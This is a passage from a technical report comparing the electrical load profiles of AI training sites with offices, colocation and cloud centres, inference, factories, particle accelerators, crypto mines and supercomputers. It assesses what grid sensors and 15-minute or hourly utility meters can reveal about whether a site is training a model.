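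Mishra and colleagues do not say what the tenant was running. They call the pattern a duty cycle of the load and report no confirmation from the customer. In an earlier Dominion case, a 14.7 Hz oscillation, the facility's owner did confirm that the power electronics in its backup supplies were the cause. The claim that the tenant was training a model is therefore an inference from the pattern. The inference is reasonable, but later papers can easily repeat it as fact. Cheerla, for example, first mentions the 0.40 Hz cycle directly after a sentence on how AI training synchronizes thousands of chips, and later calls it "workload duty cycling". The tenant's job logs would show whether it was training a model, but nobody has published them.

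The Dominion record is the best grid-side record, but it is hard to use for testing a detector of AI training because it doesn't identify whether the load came from training.

### The profiles from NERC and American Electric Power

NERC's July 2025 white paper on large loads includes a record from a 200 MW data center that it identifies as an AI training site. The company EdgeTunePower supplied the data from a high-speed recorder on a 50 MW block of the site. The record begins as that block starts a training run. Eubanks attached the white paper to *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, evidence submitted to Missouri's utility regulator.

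During the fastest ramp, demand changed at 1.9 per unit per second for about 250 milliseconds, where "per unit" means a fraction of a reference value. If that value is the block's 50 MW, power moved by about 24 MW in that time. The ramp took about five times as long as the 50 milliseconds server power supplies could in principle need to complete a change, perhaps because the servers didn't all start work at the same instant.

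During training, power fluctuated in what NERC calls jittery spikes. NERC also shows a close-up of the block switching between training and saving a checkpoint, and notes that such a switch can take less than a second. Checkpoints can therefore be visible in power measurements well outside the chips, at least at the level of a 50 MW block. Calculations from storage speeds could not establish this. NERC's text doesn't give the length of the pauses, so published estimates still vary widely.

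Chatterjee and colleagues reproduce this profile as representative of a real AI data center. They add that American Electric Power, a large US utility, has reported similar cyclic profiles from AI training loads, but they give no megawatts, frequencies or dates. This second source makes it less likely that NERC's block was an anomaly.

### Measured depth and the theoretical maximum

For comparison with these measurements, the 50,000-chip example in the previous section gave a theoretical swing of between a third and a half of the site's peak. Published figures for cooling and other overheads support that range. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry average in which a site uses about 1.56 times as much energy as its computing equipment, and a ratio of 1.09 for Google's sites. If the overheads hold steady, these ratios give theoretical swings of about 34% and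 49% of the site's peak, respectively.

| Site | Stated size | Swing | Swing as share of size | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 site with no smoothing | Any | n/a | 34–49% | Calculation |
| NERC's training block | 50 MW | About 24 MW | 48% | Recording of one ramp |
| Dominion's data center | 100 MW | 10–15 MW | 10–15% | Sensors on the grid |
| Miller's example | 1,000 MW | 500 MW | 50% | Supplier's claim |
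| Google's clusters | Not given | Tens of MW | Unknown | Operator's measurement |
| Oracle's cloud | Not given | Up to hundreds of MW | Unknown | Operator's statement |

The NERC figure describes the fastest single ramp in the record, not how far power falls in an ordinary iteration, so it doesn't confirm the theory. The block is also a quarter of its site. If the other three blocks held steady, the same 24 MW would be 12% of the site's 200 MW.

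The Dominion swing is less than half of the theoretical value. The site may have been drawing less than its 100 MW rating, since Mishra and colleagues don't report its actual draw, or one job may have filled only part of the site. If the chips were H100s and each one's draw fell by 560 watts, a swing of 10 to 15 MW would need between 18,000 and 27,000 of them, in servers that draw 19 to 28 MW at full load. If each chip's draw fell by only 210 watts, as in Ko and Zhu's assumption of a 30% drop, the swing would need 48,000 to 71,000 chips and 50 to 75 MW of servers. A swing of this size could therefore come from a deep cycle on a fifth of the site or a shallow one on most of it.

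The operator may also have deliberately limited the swing. Oracle's engineers write that operators often cap chip power and run a facility conservatively until they trust a new job's power profile. In one test, Google's engineers cut the swings by nearly half by changing how their software schedules work on the chip.

Meier and colleagues give a middle figure, but they don't cite a measurement for it. They put the baseline of a training data center at 60% to 70% of its peak, which would make the usual swing 30% to 40%. They also write that one failed machine can halt the job and remove 30% to 50% of the active load, and that this can happen tens of times a day. They describe the fall as taking microseconds, which conflicts with their statement that server power supplies stretch a change to about 50 milliseconds. If their percentages are right, a site's largest swings come from interruptions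 rather than the regular cycle.

The only swing that anyone has traced from the grid to a specific data center was 10% to 15% of the site's rating, and it was still easy to find in the spectrum because it repeated regularly. I would therefore not design a detector around the theoretical maximum. But one site is weak evidence for a general rule, and a site that did nothing to limit its swings could look quite different.

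### Why there are so few public records

Meier and colleagues note that data center operators rarely disclose their load profiles because they regard them as confidential. Competitors could use a detailed profile to learn when a company is training a model and roughly how large the job is.

Grid operators often can't see the swings either. According to NERC's white paper, few large loads have PMUs or similar instruments, and some published reports on disturbances involving large loads exist only because a high-speed recorder happened to be at or near the site. In July 2025, owners of large loads did not have to register with NERC or follow its reliability standards, and grid operators had trouble getting information from them even after large losses of load. NERC's board has since adopted its first reliability standards for computational loads.

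Cheerla's November 2026 review of 160 documents lists 19 entries of field evidence on how large computing loads behave, and most of them concern how sites respond to grid faults. Almost all the work on swings caused by computing uses synthetic power profiles or profiles derived from readings inside the servers. According to one study in the review, nobody can confirm a real facility's signature without data that its owner controls.

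Reports often reuse the few records that exist, so a pattern that appears in several reports may come from the same one or two recordings. Chatterjee and colleagues reuse NERC's profile. Meier and colleagues illustrate AI training with the normalized chip trace that Choukse and colleagues published. Their own comparison of older and newer chips uses a test profile whose timing, they warn, doesn't represent a real load.

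Utilities probably hold more measurements than they have released. Dominion had collected about a year of data on its site before an overload alarm led its engineers to study the cycle. New limits may produce more such records, and Chatterjee and colleagues list several that utilities and grid operators have proposed. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, would bar a large load from repeatedly changing its power by more than 10 MW within five seconds, while American Transmission Company would allow repeated changes of up to 25 MW. The Dominion site's swing would exceed the first limit but not the second. Enforcing either limit would require measuring the load at its grid connection often enough to see each cycle, but the limits as Chatterjee and colleagues describe them would not make those measurements public.

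## How do offices, colocation centers, factories and crypto mines draw power?

Utilities have metered ordinary loads for decades, but mostly with interval meters, whose records show how a load changes over a day or a week but not over seconds. For faster changes, engineers rely on sensors inside servers, a few grid studies and their knowledge of how the machines work.

### Offices

In *Characterizing patterns and variability of building electric load profiles* (2021), Li, Wang and colleagues analyzed a year of 15-minute readings from 188 office buildings in Northern California. On a typical working day, the load rises in the morning, peaks around noon, falls in the afternoon and settles at a base level overnight. The rise can start long before anyone arrives. In one building with a smooth profile, consumption began to climb at about 3 a.m. and returned to its base at about 9 p.m.

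Power draw is mostly low and flat on weekends and holidays. But when the researchers grouped the days by shape, 43% of the days in the low, flat group were weekdays, so it is hard to tell what a building is used for from a single quiet day. A few weeks of data are much more informative because the five-day pattern repeats. An office that draws full power for ten hours each weekday and 30% of it the rest of the time has a weekly load factor of about 0.51. A training site that runs one long job would have a load factor close to 1.

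Air conditioning raises the midday peak in hot weather, and electric heating can increase the morning rise in winter. Outdoor lighting also varies with the seasons. Some of the Californian meters recorded high consumption at night and almost none by day, and the period of high consumption lengthened and shortened with the night. The pattern shifted by an hour when the clocks changed, so the researchers concluded that these meters were recording lights that followed the sun.

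Office power use also has faster cycles of 30 to 90 minutes, which Li and colleagues attribute to equipment turning on and off. Their data could not show cycles shorter than 30 minutes because the readings were 15 minutes apart. Elevators and cooling-plant compressors change their power within seconds, but they are small loads that respond to passengers and thermostats at irregular times. If each elevator motor draws 20 kW, 500 of them would have to start together repeatedly to produce the 10 MW swing that engineers traced to the data center on Dominion's network.

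### Colocation and ordinary cloud centers

A colocation center rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, while a cloud center rents out the servers themselves. Both usually have a much flatter load than an office.

Prismatic Labs' *The Cloud Kettle Index* plots the average daily load profile of 96 data centers in London and the south and east of England, using half-hourly readings from January 2023 to April 2026. On weekdays the load varied by at most 5.8% across the day and was 3.9% lower overnight than at the midday peak. The load factor of such a day is above 0.94. A single site's load probably varies more over a day, because averaging across many sites and years smooths out differences between sites and days.

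The load is flat for two main reasons. First, a conventional data center runs many independent tasks whose fluctuations tend to cancel, as Chatterjee and colleagues explain. Second, servers draw a lot of power even when idle. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) cites an estimate that idle server power makes up 60% of the energy used in commercial clouds. If only the remaining 40% varies with the workload, a 20% drop in work overnight lowers the servers' power by just 8%.

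Measured load factors for data centers range widely, partly because analysts calculate them over different periods:

| Data | Load factor |
|---|---|
| Dominion's data center customers | About 0.90 |
| British sites, half-hourly readings | Above 0.67 |
| Hyperscale sites in Texas | Above 0.52 |

The Dominion figure comes from *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), a presentation by the head of the utility's data center practice. The figure describes the industry as a whole, but seven of the utility's 54 data center customers account for 72% of the demand, so it mostly reflects a few very large operators. Some of them may also be training AI models, so the figure may not represent conventional computing alone.

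*Powering the Future of AI* (2026) uses the other two figures to model European demand. The researchers found larger daily and seasonal swings at the Texas sites than at the British ones. Hot summers may explain part of the difference.

British data centers can draw nearly constant power through the day and still have a load factor as low as 0.67, partly because they grow. A site that adds servers steadily and doubles its load over a year has an annual load factor of 0.75, even if its power is constant within each day. A single unusually high half-hour also lowers the load factor, because it sets the peak. A low annual load factor is therefore weak evidence that a site's work rises and falls over the day.

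Utilization differs from load factor. UK Power Networks, the grid company that released half-hourly data for these British sites, calculates utilization by dividing each site's draw by the maximum capacity its owner has booked. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* reports an average utilization of just over 20%, and only 12% at the sites with the highest-voltage connections. Owners often book capacity years before they need it. A site that steadily draws 4 MW through a 20 MW connection has a utilization of 20% and a load factor of 1.

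Computer Weekly attributes spikes in the load data from late 2024 onward to large AI training runs, and a jagged rise that began in November 2025 to a new cluster of Nvidia chips in Surrey. The data can't confirm either explanation, because the sites are anonymous, the readings are half-hourly, and the ratio of load to booked capacity also changes when the booked capacity does.

*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) assumes that a conventional hyperscale site draws 58% of its rated capacity and that a site weighted toward AI draws 70%. The gap between these assumed figures is modest, so the share of rated capacity a site draws would be a poor way to tell the two kinds apart.

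Weather affects power draw most at small sites. During the heatwaves of summer 2025, when temperatures reached 35.8°C in Kent, utilization rose sharply at the smallest British data centers. Computer Weekly attributes this to their older air conditioners, which can draw two or three times their normal power above 30°C.

*Non-Conforming Load Pattern Analysis* (Ghosh, Luthra and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Dominion, describes data center consumption as "highly non-conforming and irregular" compared with homes and industry. Grid engineers call a load conforming if it rises and falls with the usual regional pattern of weather and time of day. A flat load doesn't conform either, so the paper's disagreement with sources that describe data center load as flat is partly a matter of terminology.

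In slides from a June 2026 presentation posted by ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, Dominion's engineers expect hyperscale sites to be steady, company-owned sites to follow the business cycle, and colocation sites to be erratic and "spiky" because tenants differ. These are expectations for single transformers, not measurements. One transformer may supply only a few tenants, so their fluctuations cancel out less. Spikes at a transformer in Virginia would therefore be consistent with the flat British average. Vercellino and colleagues add that colocation operators often have a limited view of what racks or servers are using, so they may not be able to explain a spike.

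### AI inference

Inference is the most important comparison because it uses the same chips as training. Over a day, its power draw rises and falls with the requests that people and programs send.

*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) measured the power of Microsoft servers every 250 milliseconds and used the results to simulate a hall of 240 servers handling one day of requests to a real coding service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Power peaked during an afternoon surge and fell toward the idle level overnight. The simulated site averaged 0.63 MW against a peak of 0.75 MW, a load factor of 0.84, and its largest change between consecutive 15-minute blocks was 0.11 MW, or about 15% of the peak. Programmers tend to work office hours, so power use would probably vary less over the day for a chat service with users in many time zones.

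A single server's power draw changes quickly and by a large amount. Its chips draw 80–90% of their thermal design power while they process a prompt (the prefill phase) and 40–60% while they generate the answer (the decode phase). An H100 drops from around 600 watts to around 350. Modern serving software mixes the phases, so a server's power depends mostly on how many requests it is handling and whether any of them have just arrived.

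Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded chip power every 100 milliseconds in 405 inference runs on three models of Nvidia chip. The timing of requests affected the shape of the power curve more than any other factor they tested. Under a steady stream of requests, the gap between a server's low and high power could be as small as about 20 watts. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the chips fell idle between them, the gap widened to about 1,100 watts, and the fastest ramps became about twenty times steeper. Ramps were also larger at a moderate load than at a very heavy one, because a chip already at its power limit cannot draw more.

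The same experiments also produced a power pattern a little like that of training. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, the requests started together, finished at similar times and were replaced by a new batch. Power then repeated with what they call a batch-turnover period, which is close to the average time a request takes. If each answer has 128 pieces of text and the server needs 20 milliseconds per piece, the cycle lasts about 2.6 seconds, a frequency of 0.39 Hz, almost exactly that of the Dominion site. If the answers are four times as long and each piece takes 25 milliseconds, the frequency falls to 0.08 Hz.

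A whole inference site would have a line like this in its spectrum only if many servers switched batches at the same moments, and nothing in ordinary serving makes them do so. Users also ask for answers of very different lengths, which makes the cycle within each server less regular. A site that processes millions of similar documents overnight could come closer, since its operator controls both the length and the timing of the requests.

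Combining the power draw of many servers smooths out most of the fast fluctuations. In the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 0.583 for one server and 0.127 for the whole 240-server site. If the servers had been fully independent, the site's figure would have been about 0.04. Most of the difference probably comes from the daily cycle, which all the servers share. For a 50,000-chip site with 6,250 independent servers, the same arithmetic gives less than 1%, compared with 38% for the chips in the earlier lockstep example.

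This result depends on the assumption that servers are independent. Wilkins and colleagues gave each server its own shifted copy of the request stream, and they warn that real traffic can be more correlated, which would reduce the smoothing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) likewise describes variation in inference as random and variation in training as caused by the software that schedules the job. A surge of users can raise the load of a whole inference site at once, but it does not repeat every two seconds for a week, as training swings can.

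### Factories and heavy machinery

Some industrial plants run continuously and look a lot like a training site on a billing meter. The clearest case is an aluminum smelter, which passes current through molten material day and night. The metal can freeze in the cells if power is off for several hours. A tonne of aluminum takes roughly 14 MWh, so a smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws an average of about 800 MW. Chemical plants that split brine into chlorine and caustic soda have similarly steady loads. Hydrogen plants, another kind of large load that Meier and colleagues cover, can also draw power steadily, unless they run only when it is cheap.

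*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* also compares training to a large, relatively firm industrial load at the hourly scale that grid planners use. A smelter has no reason to change its power draw sharply within seconds, but the paper notes that scheduled pauses can take a training site from near full power to a floor of 20–25% in that time, and back just as quickly.

Steelmaking loads vary much more. An electric arc furnace melts scrap with an arc between electrodes and the metal. Melting a tonne takes about 400 kWh, so a furnace that melts 100 tonnes in 40 minutes averages 60 MW. The arc changes length as the scrap shifts and collapses, so power can jump by tens of megawatts several times a second. These changes cover a wide band of frequencies, up to 10 Hz and beyond, and can make nearby lamps flicker. The furnace's spectrum is therefore a broad hump without the narrow lines of a training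 job. Its load also has a distinctive hourly pattern because the furnace stops between batches while workers tap the steel and load new scrap. If melting takes 40 minutes of every hour, the load factor is about 0.67.

A rolling mill draws a block of power each time a slab of metal passes between the rolls. A pass takes from a few seconds to tens of seconds, and its duration changes as the slab gets thinner and longer. This produces a repeating but uneven pattern, mostly slower than 0.1 Hz, that stops at the end of the shift. Large rotary pumps draw steady power while they run, and their load jumps only when they start or stop. The load from piston pumps and compressors varies within each turn of the shaft because their resistance changes. At 300 turns a minute, this produces a regular ripple at 5 Hz, which is faster than a training iteration.

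The closest match to AI training in the older engineering literature is the particle accelerator. *Evaluation of the impact of a large cyclic load* (Rostamkolai, Piwko and Matusik, 1994) describes a load on the Long Island Lighting Company's network that cycled at 0.3 to 7.5 Hz, with peak-to-trough swings of up to 20 MW. The load was probably an accelerator, since the paper's index terms include "synchrotrons" and "laboratories" and Brookhaven National Laboratory has long operated one on Long Island. A synchrotron steers particles around a ring with magnets whose field must grow as the particles gain energy. The magnets draw more and more power, give much of it back, and repeat the cycle for each batch of particles.

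The Long Island load closely resembles AI training. Its power swing was larger than the 10 to 15 MW that Mishra and colleagues traced to a data center. It could operate at any frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, the band that Kimpson and colleagues search for signs of training. It would also have produced narrow spectral lines, because the magnets repeat a programmed cycle. The concern for the grid was the same. Rostamkolai and colleagues found that the network responded strongly when the load's frequency matched one of the network's natural frequencies.

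*Dynamic Response of a Large Power System to a Cyclic Load* (Pinneilo and Van Ness, 1971) examines a 200-billion-electronvolt accelerator that drew pulses of power straight from the high-voltage network of the American Midwest. Pinneilo and Van Ness describe it as the first known large accelerator to do so without a motor-generator set, a heavy spinning machine that sits between the grid and the magnets and absorbs the pulses.

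Large particle accelerators are very few, though, and their locations are public, so an analyst who found a steady spectral line near 1 Hz could rule them out by checking a map. Ruling out an ordinary factory with a machine that repeats a heavy stroke every second or two would take more work. It is hard to judge how many such factories exist because few published records capture load changes this fast.

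### Crypto mines

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that, when combined with a block of transactions and put through a fixed calculation, gives a result below a set threshold. Each machine guesses repeatedly without needing results from the others, so a mine has no common step or communication phase. Its power draw stays almost constant at all hours, which is why an unexplained flat load at night can help a utility find a hidden mine.

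Electricity is most of a crypto mine's running cost, so owners deliberately shut machines down when the power costs more than the coins are worth. For example, a group of machines that draws 20 kilowatts uses 480 kWh a day. If it earns $48 a day, it loses money whenever power costs more than 10 cents per kWh, and the owner should turn it off. A mine that shuts down for 400 hours a year and otherwise runs at constant power has a load factor of about 0.95.

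Training sites have much less reason to shut down when power prices rise, because their chips are expensive. If an H100 earns $2 an hour and uses 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, power would have to cost $1.60 per kWh before switching it off made sense. Prices rise that high only in rare emergencies. A flat load that often drops to almost nothing on hot afternoons, when grid demand and power prices are highest, is therefore more likely to be a mine than a training site. This pattern won't help identify mines with fixed-price contracts.

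How quickly a new customer fills the capacity that Dominion builds for it can also help identify the type of customer. According to Blackwell's presentation, crypto miners take about a year, cloud companies three to five years and colocation companies five to seven.

A mine can still produce fast swings by accident. Chatterjee and colleagues describe how power at a large Texas mine oscillated as the load ramped in October 2024. A sensor that reported 30 times a second showed a swing of 25 MW at about 7.5 Hz. A faster recorder at the same spot measured the actual swing, 50 MW at about 23 Hz. The slower sensor had weakened the swing and aliased it to a lower frequency. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute such oscillations at data centers without AI training to power electronics and their controls. An owner confirmed the same cause for the 14.7 Hz oscillation at another Dominion customer. These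 oscillations can be as large as any that a training job produces, but 23 Hz is far too fast for the iterations of a large model.

### Scientific supercomputers

Many scientific programs work in steps, much as AI training does. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns some to each processor. After each step of simulated time, neighboring processors exchange the values at the edges of their blocks and wait for the data to arrive. The program also pauses now and then to write results to storage, as a training job does at a checkpoint.

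The length of each step determines whether a meter at the grid connection could register the power swing. A molecular simulation that takes one millisecond per step cycles its power at 1,000 Hz, and the servers' power supplies erase the swing. A climate model that takes half a second per step would cycle at 2 Hz, slow enough to reach the grid. The depth of the dip also matters, and it depends on how long the processors wait for data. Programmers try to minimize the wait by sending data while the calculation continues.

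Measurements are scarce. *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola, 2025) uses power profiles from the Supercloud, an MIT computing cluster with many kinds of users. One profile settles into a persistent oscillation of nearly 20% from peak to trough. However, the data include training and inference of language models, and the paper uses this profile to represent the start of a sustained heavy job such as training. The profile is therefore evidence that a shared research cluster's power draw can oscillate, but not that a purely scientific program's would. The paper also applies the profiles to much larger loads in a power grid model. This assumes that a large site's power draw would swing in the same proportion as a small one's.

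A supercomputer that serves many users runs a mixture of jobs, so its total power depends on the queue. The steps of different jobs also drift in and out of sync. A single simulation that fills the whole machine for days is the hardest case to tell from training. Without the operator's job records, an outsider would have to rely on details such as the shape of the power dips and how the step length changes over the run.

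### The loads side by side

In the table, "est." marks a value that comes from a worked example or from how the equipment operates, without a measurement behind it.

| Load | Load factor | Daily shape | Weather dependence | Swing over seconds | Typical frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | Close to 1 on minute averages (est.) | Flat for weeks, with sudden drops | Low, through cooling | 10–15% of site rating at Dominion's site; 34–49% of peak in theory | 0.1–1 Hz, with harmonics |
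| Office | About 0.5 (est.) | Hump on working days, low at night and on weekends | High | Small and irregular | No steady line; equipment cycles of 30–90 minutes |
| Colocation and cloud | 0.9 at Dominion; above 0.67 in Britain; above 0.52 in Texas | Within 5.8% on an average British weekday | Low at large sites, high at small ones | Small, because jobs are independent | None from the computing |
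| AI inference | 0.84 (simulated) | Follows users | Low, through cooling | Large for one server; under 1% for a big site (est.) | Irregular; batch cycles near 0.1–0.4 Hz on one server (est.) |
| Smelter or chemical plant | Above 0.9 (est.) | Flat | Low | Small | None |
| Arc furnace | About 0.67 (est.) | Repeats with each batch of steel | Low | Tens of MW, erratic (est.) | Broad band, up to 10 Hz and beyond (est.) |
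| Rolling mill | Depends on shifts | Follows shifts | Low | Large with each pass (est.) | Mostly below 0.1 Hz (est.) |
| Particle accelerator | Depends on experiments | Steady during a run (est.) | Low | Up to 20 MW on Long Island | 0.3–7.5 Hz |
| Crypto mine | About 0.95 (est.) | Flat, with shutdowns at high prices | Indirect, through power prices | Small, except for control faults (50 MW in Texas) | None normally; 23 Hz in the Texas fault |
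| Scientific supercomputer | Depends on the job queue | Changes as jobs start and end | Low, through cooling | Nearly 20% in one mixed-use profile | From under 1 Hz to 1,000 Hz, set by the program's step (est.) |

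## What can 15-minute and hourly utility metering show?

Interval meters miss the fast swings that set training apart from other loads, but utilities already hold their readings for most customers.

### What a billing meter stores

Many commercial meters record reactive energy as well as active energy in each block. UK Power Networks holds half-hourly data of both kinds for more than 100 data centers and combines them into apparent power, which determines how large the cables must be. The ratio of active to apparent power might help tell a factory from a data center, because electric motors draw a lot of reactive power and modern server power supplies draw little. But many factories install equipment that corrects the ratio. UK Power Networks publishes only apparent power, as a share of each site's booked capacity, so outsiders can't test the idea on its data.

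Smart meters usually report every 15 to 30 minutes, according to *EnThM* (2026), a paper on detecting electricity theft. The US Energy Information Administration counts a meter as advanced if it records use at least hourly and delivers the readings to the utility and the customer at least once a day, according to its page *How many smart meters are installed in the United States*. US utilities had about 119 million such meters in 2022, 72% of the total. EPRI Journal cites a newer federal count of nearly 130 million, or almost 77%. At rural electric cooperatives, the share rose from 48% in 2013 to 87% in 2024, according to NRECA's *AMI Deployment Update* (2026).

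Most of these meters are in homes. Nearly all large sites probably have one, because utilities usually bill them for peak demand as well as energy, which requires block readings. EIA's definition also includes real-time meters that can transmit instantaneous readings, so a utility may be able to collect finer data from some customers than it uses for billing.

### What averaging removes

The formula given earlier for the share of a swing that survives averaging follows from a short integral. If part of a site's power swings as $A\cos(2\pi f t)$, with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, its average over a block of length $T$ centered on time $m$ is

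$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{m-T/2}^{m+T/2} A\cos(2\pi f t)\,dt \;=\; A\,\frac{\sin(\pi f T)}{\pi f T}\,\cos(2\pi f m)$$

The last term is the swing at the middle of the block, and the fraction in front of it is the factor by which averaging scales the amplitude. The block contains $fT$ cycles. Each whole cycle cancels out because it has as much power above the mean as below it, so only an unfinished cycle affects the average, and its effect is spread over the whole block. Since a sine never exceeds 1, at most $1/(\pi f T)$ of the amplitude remains.

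The data center on Dominion's network swung by up to 15 MW from peak to trough every 2.5 seconds, which is an amplitude of 7.5 MW at 0.4 Hz. A 15-minute block holds 360 of these cycles, so at most $1/(360\pi)$, or 0.09%, of the amplitude remains in the block's average. That is about 7 kW on a site rated at 100 MW. At exactly 0.4 Hz the swing averages to zero, because the block holds a whole number of cycles. At 0.4006 Hz there is half a cycle left over, and nearly the full 7 kW remains.

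Seven kilowatts over 15 minutes is less than 2 kWh, a change too small to register in meter readings taken in steps of 10 kWh. Dominion's tariff permitted such steps until the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025), the state's utility regulator, approved removing that wording.

Collecting more readings doesn't help either. A year of data can reveal a cycle too weak to notice in a day of data only if the cycle's frequency stays constant to within about 0.00000003 Hz (one divided by the length of the record). A training job's speed drifts enough within a day to shift the frequency by far more than that.

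The training signal is lost at much shorter intervals than utilities use. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, no detector did better than chance with one reading every two seconds, and a 15-minute meter takes readings 450 times less often.

A block's total can still change when the job's timing changes. Suppose that an iteration has two seconds of computing and that a congested network link lengthens the communication phase from 0.5 to 0.75 seconds. The site then spends 73% of its time at the higher power level instead of 80%. If the two levels are 15 MW apart, the average falls by 1.1 MW, which is more than 150 times what remains of the swing itself in the block average. But a 1% fall in a site's reading has many ordinary causes, including a cool evening.

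### What the readings still contain

Anything that lasts for several metering intervals appears almost unchanged in the readings. This includes the site's level of demand, load factor, daily and weekly shape, response to weather, long outages, and lasting steps up or down. A shorter event changes the reading in proportion to its length. If a site drops to half power for 60 seconds, the lost energy equals 30 seconds at full power, which lowers a 900-second reading by 3.3%.

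| Block length | Most that survives of a 7.5 MW swing at 0.4 Hz | Effect of a 60-second drop to half power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99 kW | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 20 kW | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 7 kW | 3.3% |
| 30 minutes | 3 kW | 1.7% |
| 1 hour | 2 kW | 0.8% |

The last column assumes that the drop falls inside a single block.

Long checkpoints could therefore appear in 15-minute data. The longest that Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues assume last three minutes, reduce power to 40% of normal and occur every 20 minutes. If the whole site's load falls that far, each pause lowers the average for its 15-minute block by 12%. Three of every four blocks contain a pause, so the readings repeat every hour. Hourly data would not show this pattern, because every hour contains three pauses and every reading is 9% below normal. Checkpoints in real jobs are less regular, which would blur the 15-minute pattern.

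Unplanned stops may be a better clue. If each of the stops that Meier and colleagues describe cut the load by 30% to 50% for five minutes, it would lower a 15-minute reading by 10% to 17%, well above the 5.8% by which the average British data center's load varies over a weekday. A conventional site with many independent tenants is unlikely to lose that much load several times a day and recover within minutes. Frequent, irregular dips on an otherwise flat record are probably the best evidence of training that an interval meter can provide. This idea is untested, because there seems to be no public interval record from a site whose owner has confirmed that it was used for training.

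Synchronized iterations can't cause the spikes or the jagged rise in the British half-hourly records, although Computer Weekly cites them as an explanation, because a half-hour average keeps at most 0.04% of a 0.4 Hz swing. Checkpoints, which the article also mentions, are little better as an explanation. A one-minute checkpoint at half power would lower one site's reading by 1.7%, but the jagged line covers 12 sites, so their combined reading would fall by only about 0.14%. Whole jobs starting and stopping could produce both features. So could operators installing and testing new chips, which requires no training run.

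### Does a flat load point to training?

A long training run's power draw is nearly flat when averaged over minutes, so load factor is the obvious metric to test. The Virginia State Corporation Commission has ordered a new Dominion rate class, starting in January 2027, for customers with a demand of at least 25 MW and a load factor of at least 75%. New members must sign 14-year contracts and pay minimum charges, which protect other customers if a large site closes early. Any site that meets both thresholds qualifies, whatever it uses the power for.

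Offices have load factors of around 0.5, so they clearly fail this test, and their weekly pattern is regular enough to reveal errors in a utility's records. *Modelling the Demand and Uncertainty of Low Voltage Networks* (2019) examined two years of demand on six local supply lines. One was recorded as lighting for a landlord's common areas, but its load fell at weekends, and the researchers concluded that it served a business and had been mislabeled. Interval data can therefore rule out an ordinary office at any size that matters for large training runs. A small cluster in an office basement is harder to identify. The 150 kilowatts that BLOOM's training used would only raise the building's night-time base load, as a new server room or refrigerated store would.

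Colocation and cloud centers had flat loads before large AI clusters existed, so a flat load does not identify a training site. *Carbon Explorer* (2022) reports that processor use at Meta's data centers swung by about 20% over the day, but the gap between highest and lowest power was only around 4% on average. *Prefiled Direct Testimony of Gregory Abbott* (2025) gives projected load factors of 92% to 93% for Dominion's data centers and 56% to 58% for the rest of its system. Abbott, a former deputy director on the regulator's staff, was testifying for an environmental group. The data center figure covers all the centers together, and a group usually has a higher load factor than its members because their peaks come at different times. Even so, these figures leave almost no room for a training site to have a flatter load than an ordinary data center.

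The test can also miss sites that train models, because their load isn't always flat. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 10 MW colocation center that ran only training and fine-tuning jobs, with job timing and sizes adapted from Shanghai AI Lab records. The load followed a daily cycle because staff submit more jobs at some hours than at others, and the cycle was clearest when the site was 40% to 60% busy. As the site filled up, the load became flatter, with a lower ratio of peak to average power. Even with every server in use, the site never drew more than about 7.3 MW, so a load well below rated power would not have ruled out training either.

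Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's load profile generator, a planning tool, lets users set the workload (training, inference or a mixture) separately from the daily pattern. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) used it to produce two profiles for the same mixed workload. One follows business hours, and the other is almost flat, with an average of 83.3 MW, a peak of 87.9 MW and a load factor of 94.7%. Both are synthetic, but they illustrate why a utility can't infer the workload from the load shape. Interval data therefore gives little help in identifying the workload at colocation and cloud centers, unless a site shows the sudden deep dips described above.

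Crypto mines also have flat loads, apart from the shutdowns that many make when power is expensive. Majumder and Aravena (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, studied mining firms in Texas, where a single firm can use up to 700 MW. The firms' power use depended mainly on temperature and electricity prices, and had no direct correlation with short-term changes in the coins' exchange rate. Hourly readings, compared with public price and weather records, are therefore enough to recognize a mine that responds to the market.

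Industrial load patterns vary with plants' working hours. *Uncertainty quantification in load profiles with rising EV and PV adoption* (2025) sorted 50 industrial load profiles into three types by their average weekday pattern. One type draws steady power day and night, one dips in the morning, and one rises and falls with the plant's operations. An analyst could exclude plants of the last type as quickly as offices, but plants of the steady type resemble a training site.

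Abbott writes that when data centers first connected to Dominion's system in the early 2010s, they "did not look different from traditional high load factor industrial customers", and the utility put them in the same rate classes. Dominion planned to move eight customers that are not data centers into the new class, the largest with a contract for about 179 MW. Even if all 51 of its 2024 data center customers qualified, about one in seven members of the class would not be a data center, and Dominion serves the largest data center market in the world. In a region with many smelters and chemical plants, most of the qualifying sites could be factories.

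The size of a load helps a little in identifying it. Abbott reports that most new data center requests to Dominion are for 300 MW campuses, and that no other kind of customer had asked for that much in five years. A new, flat 300 MW load in Virginia is therefore almost certainly a data center. The number of workers on site is a better clue. Abbott compares a typical data center, which has about 50 permanent workers, to the Newport News shipyard, which uses a similar amount of power and employs about 25,000 people. Meter data can't distinguish training from continuous industry, but a look at the site usually can.

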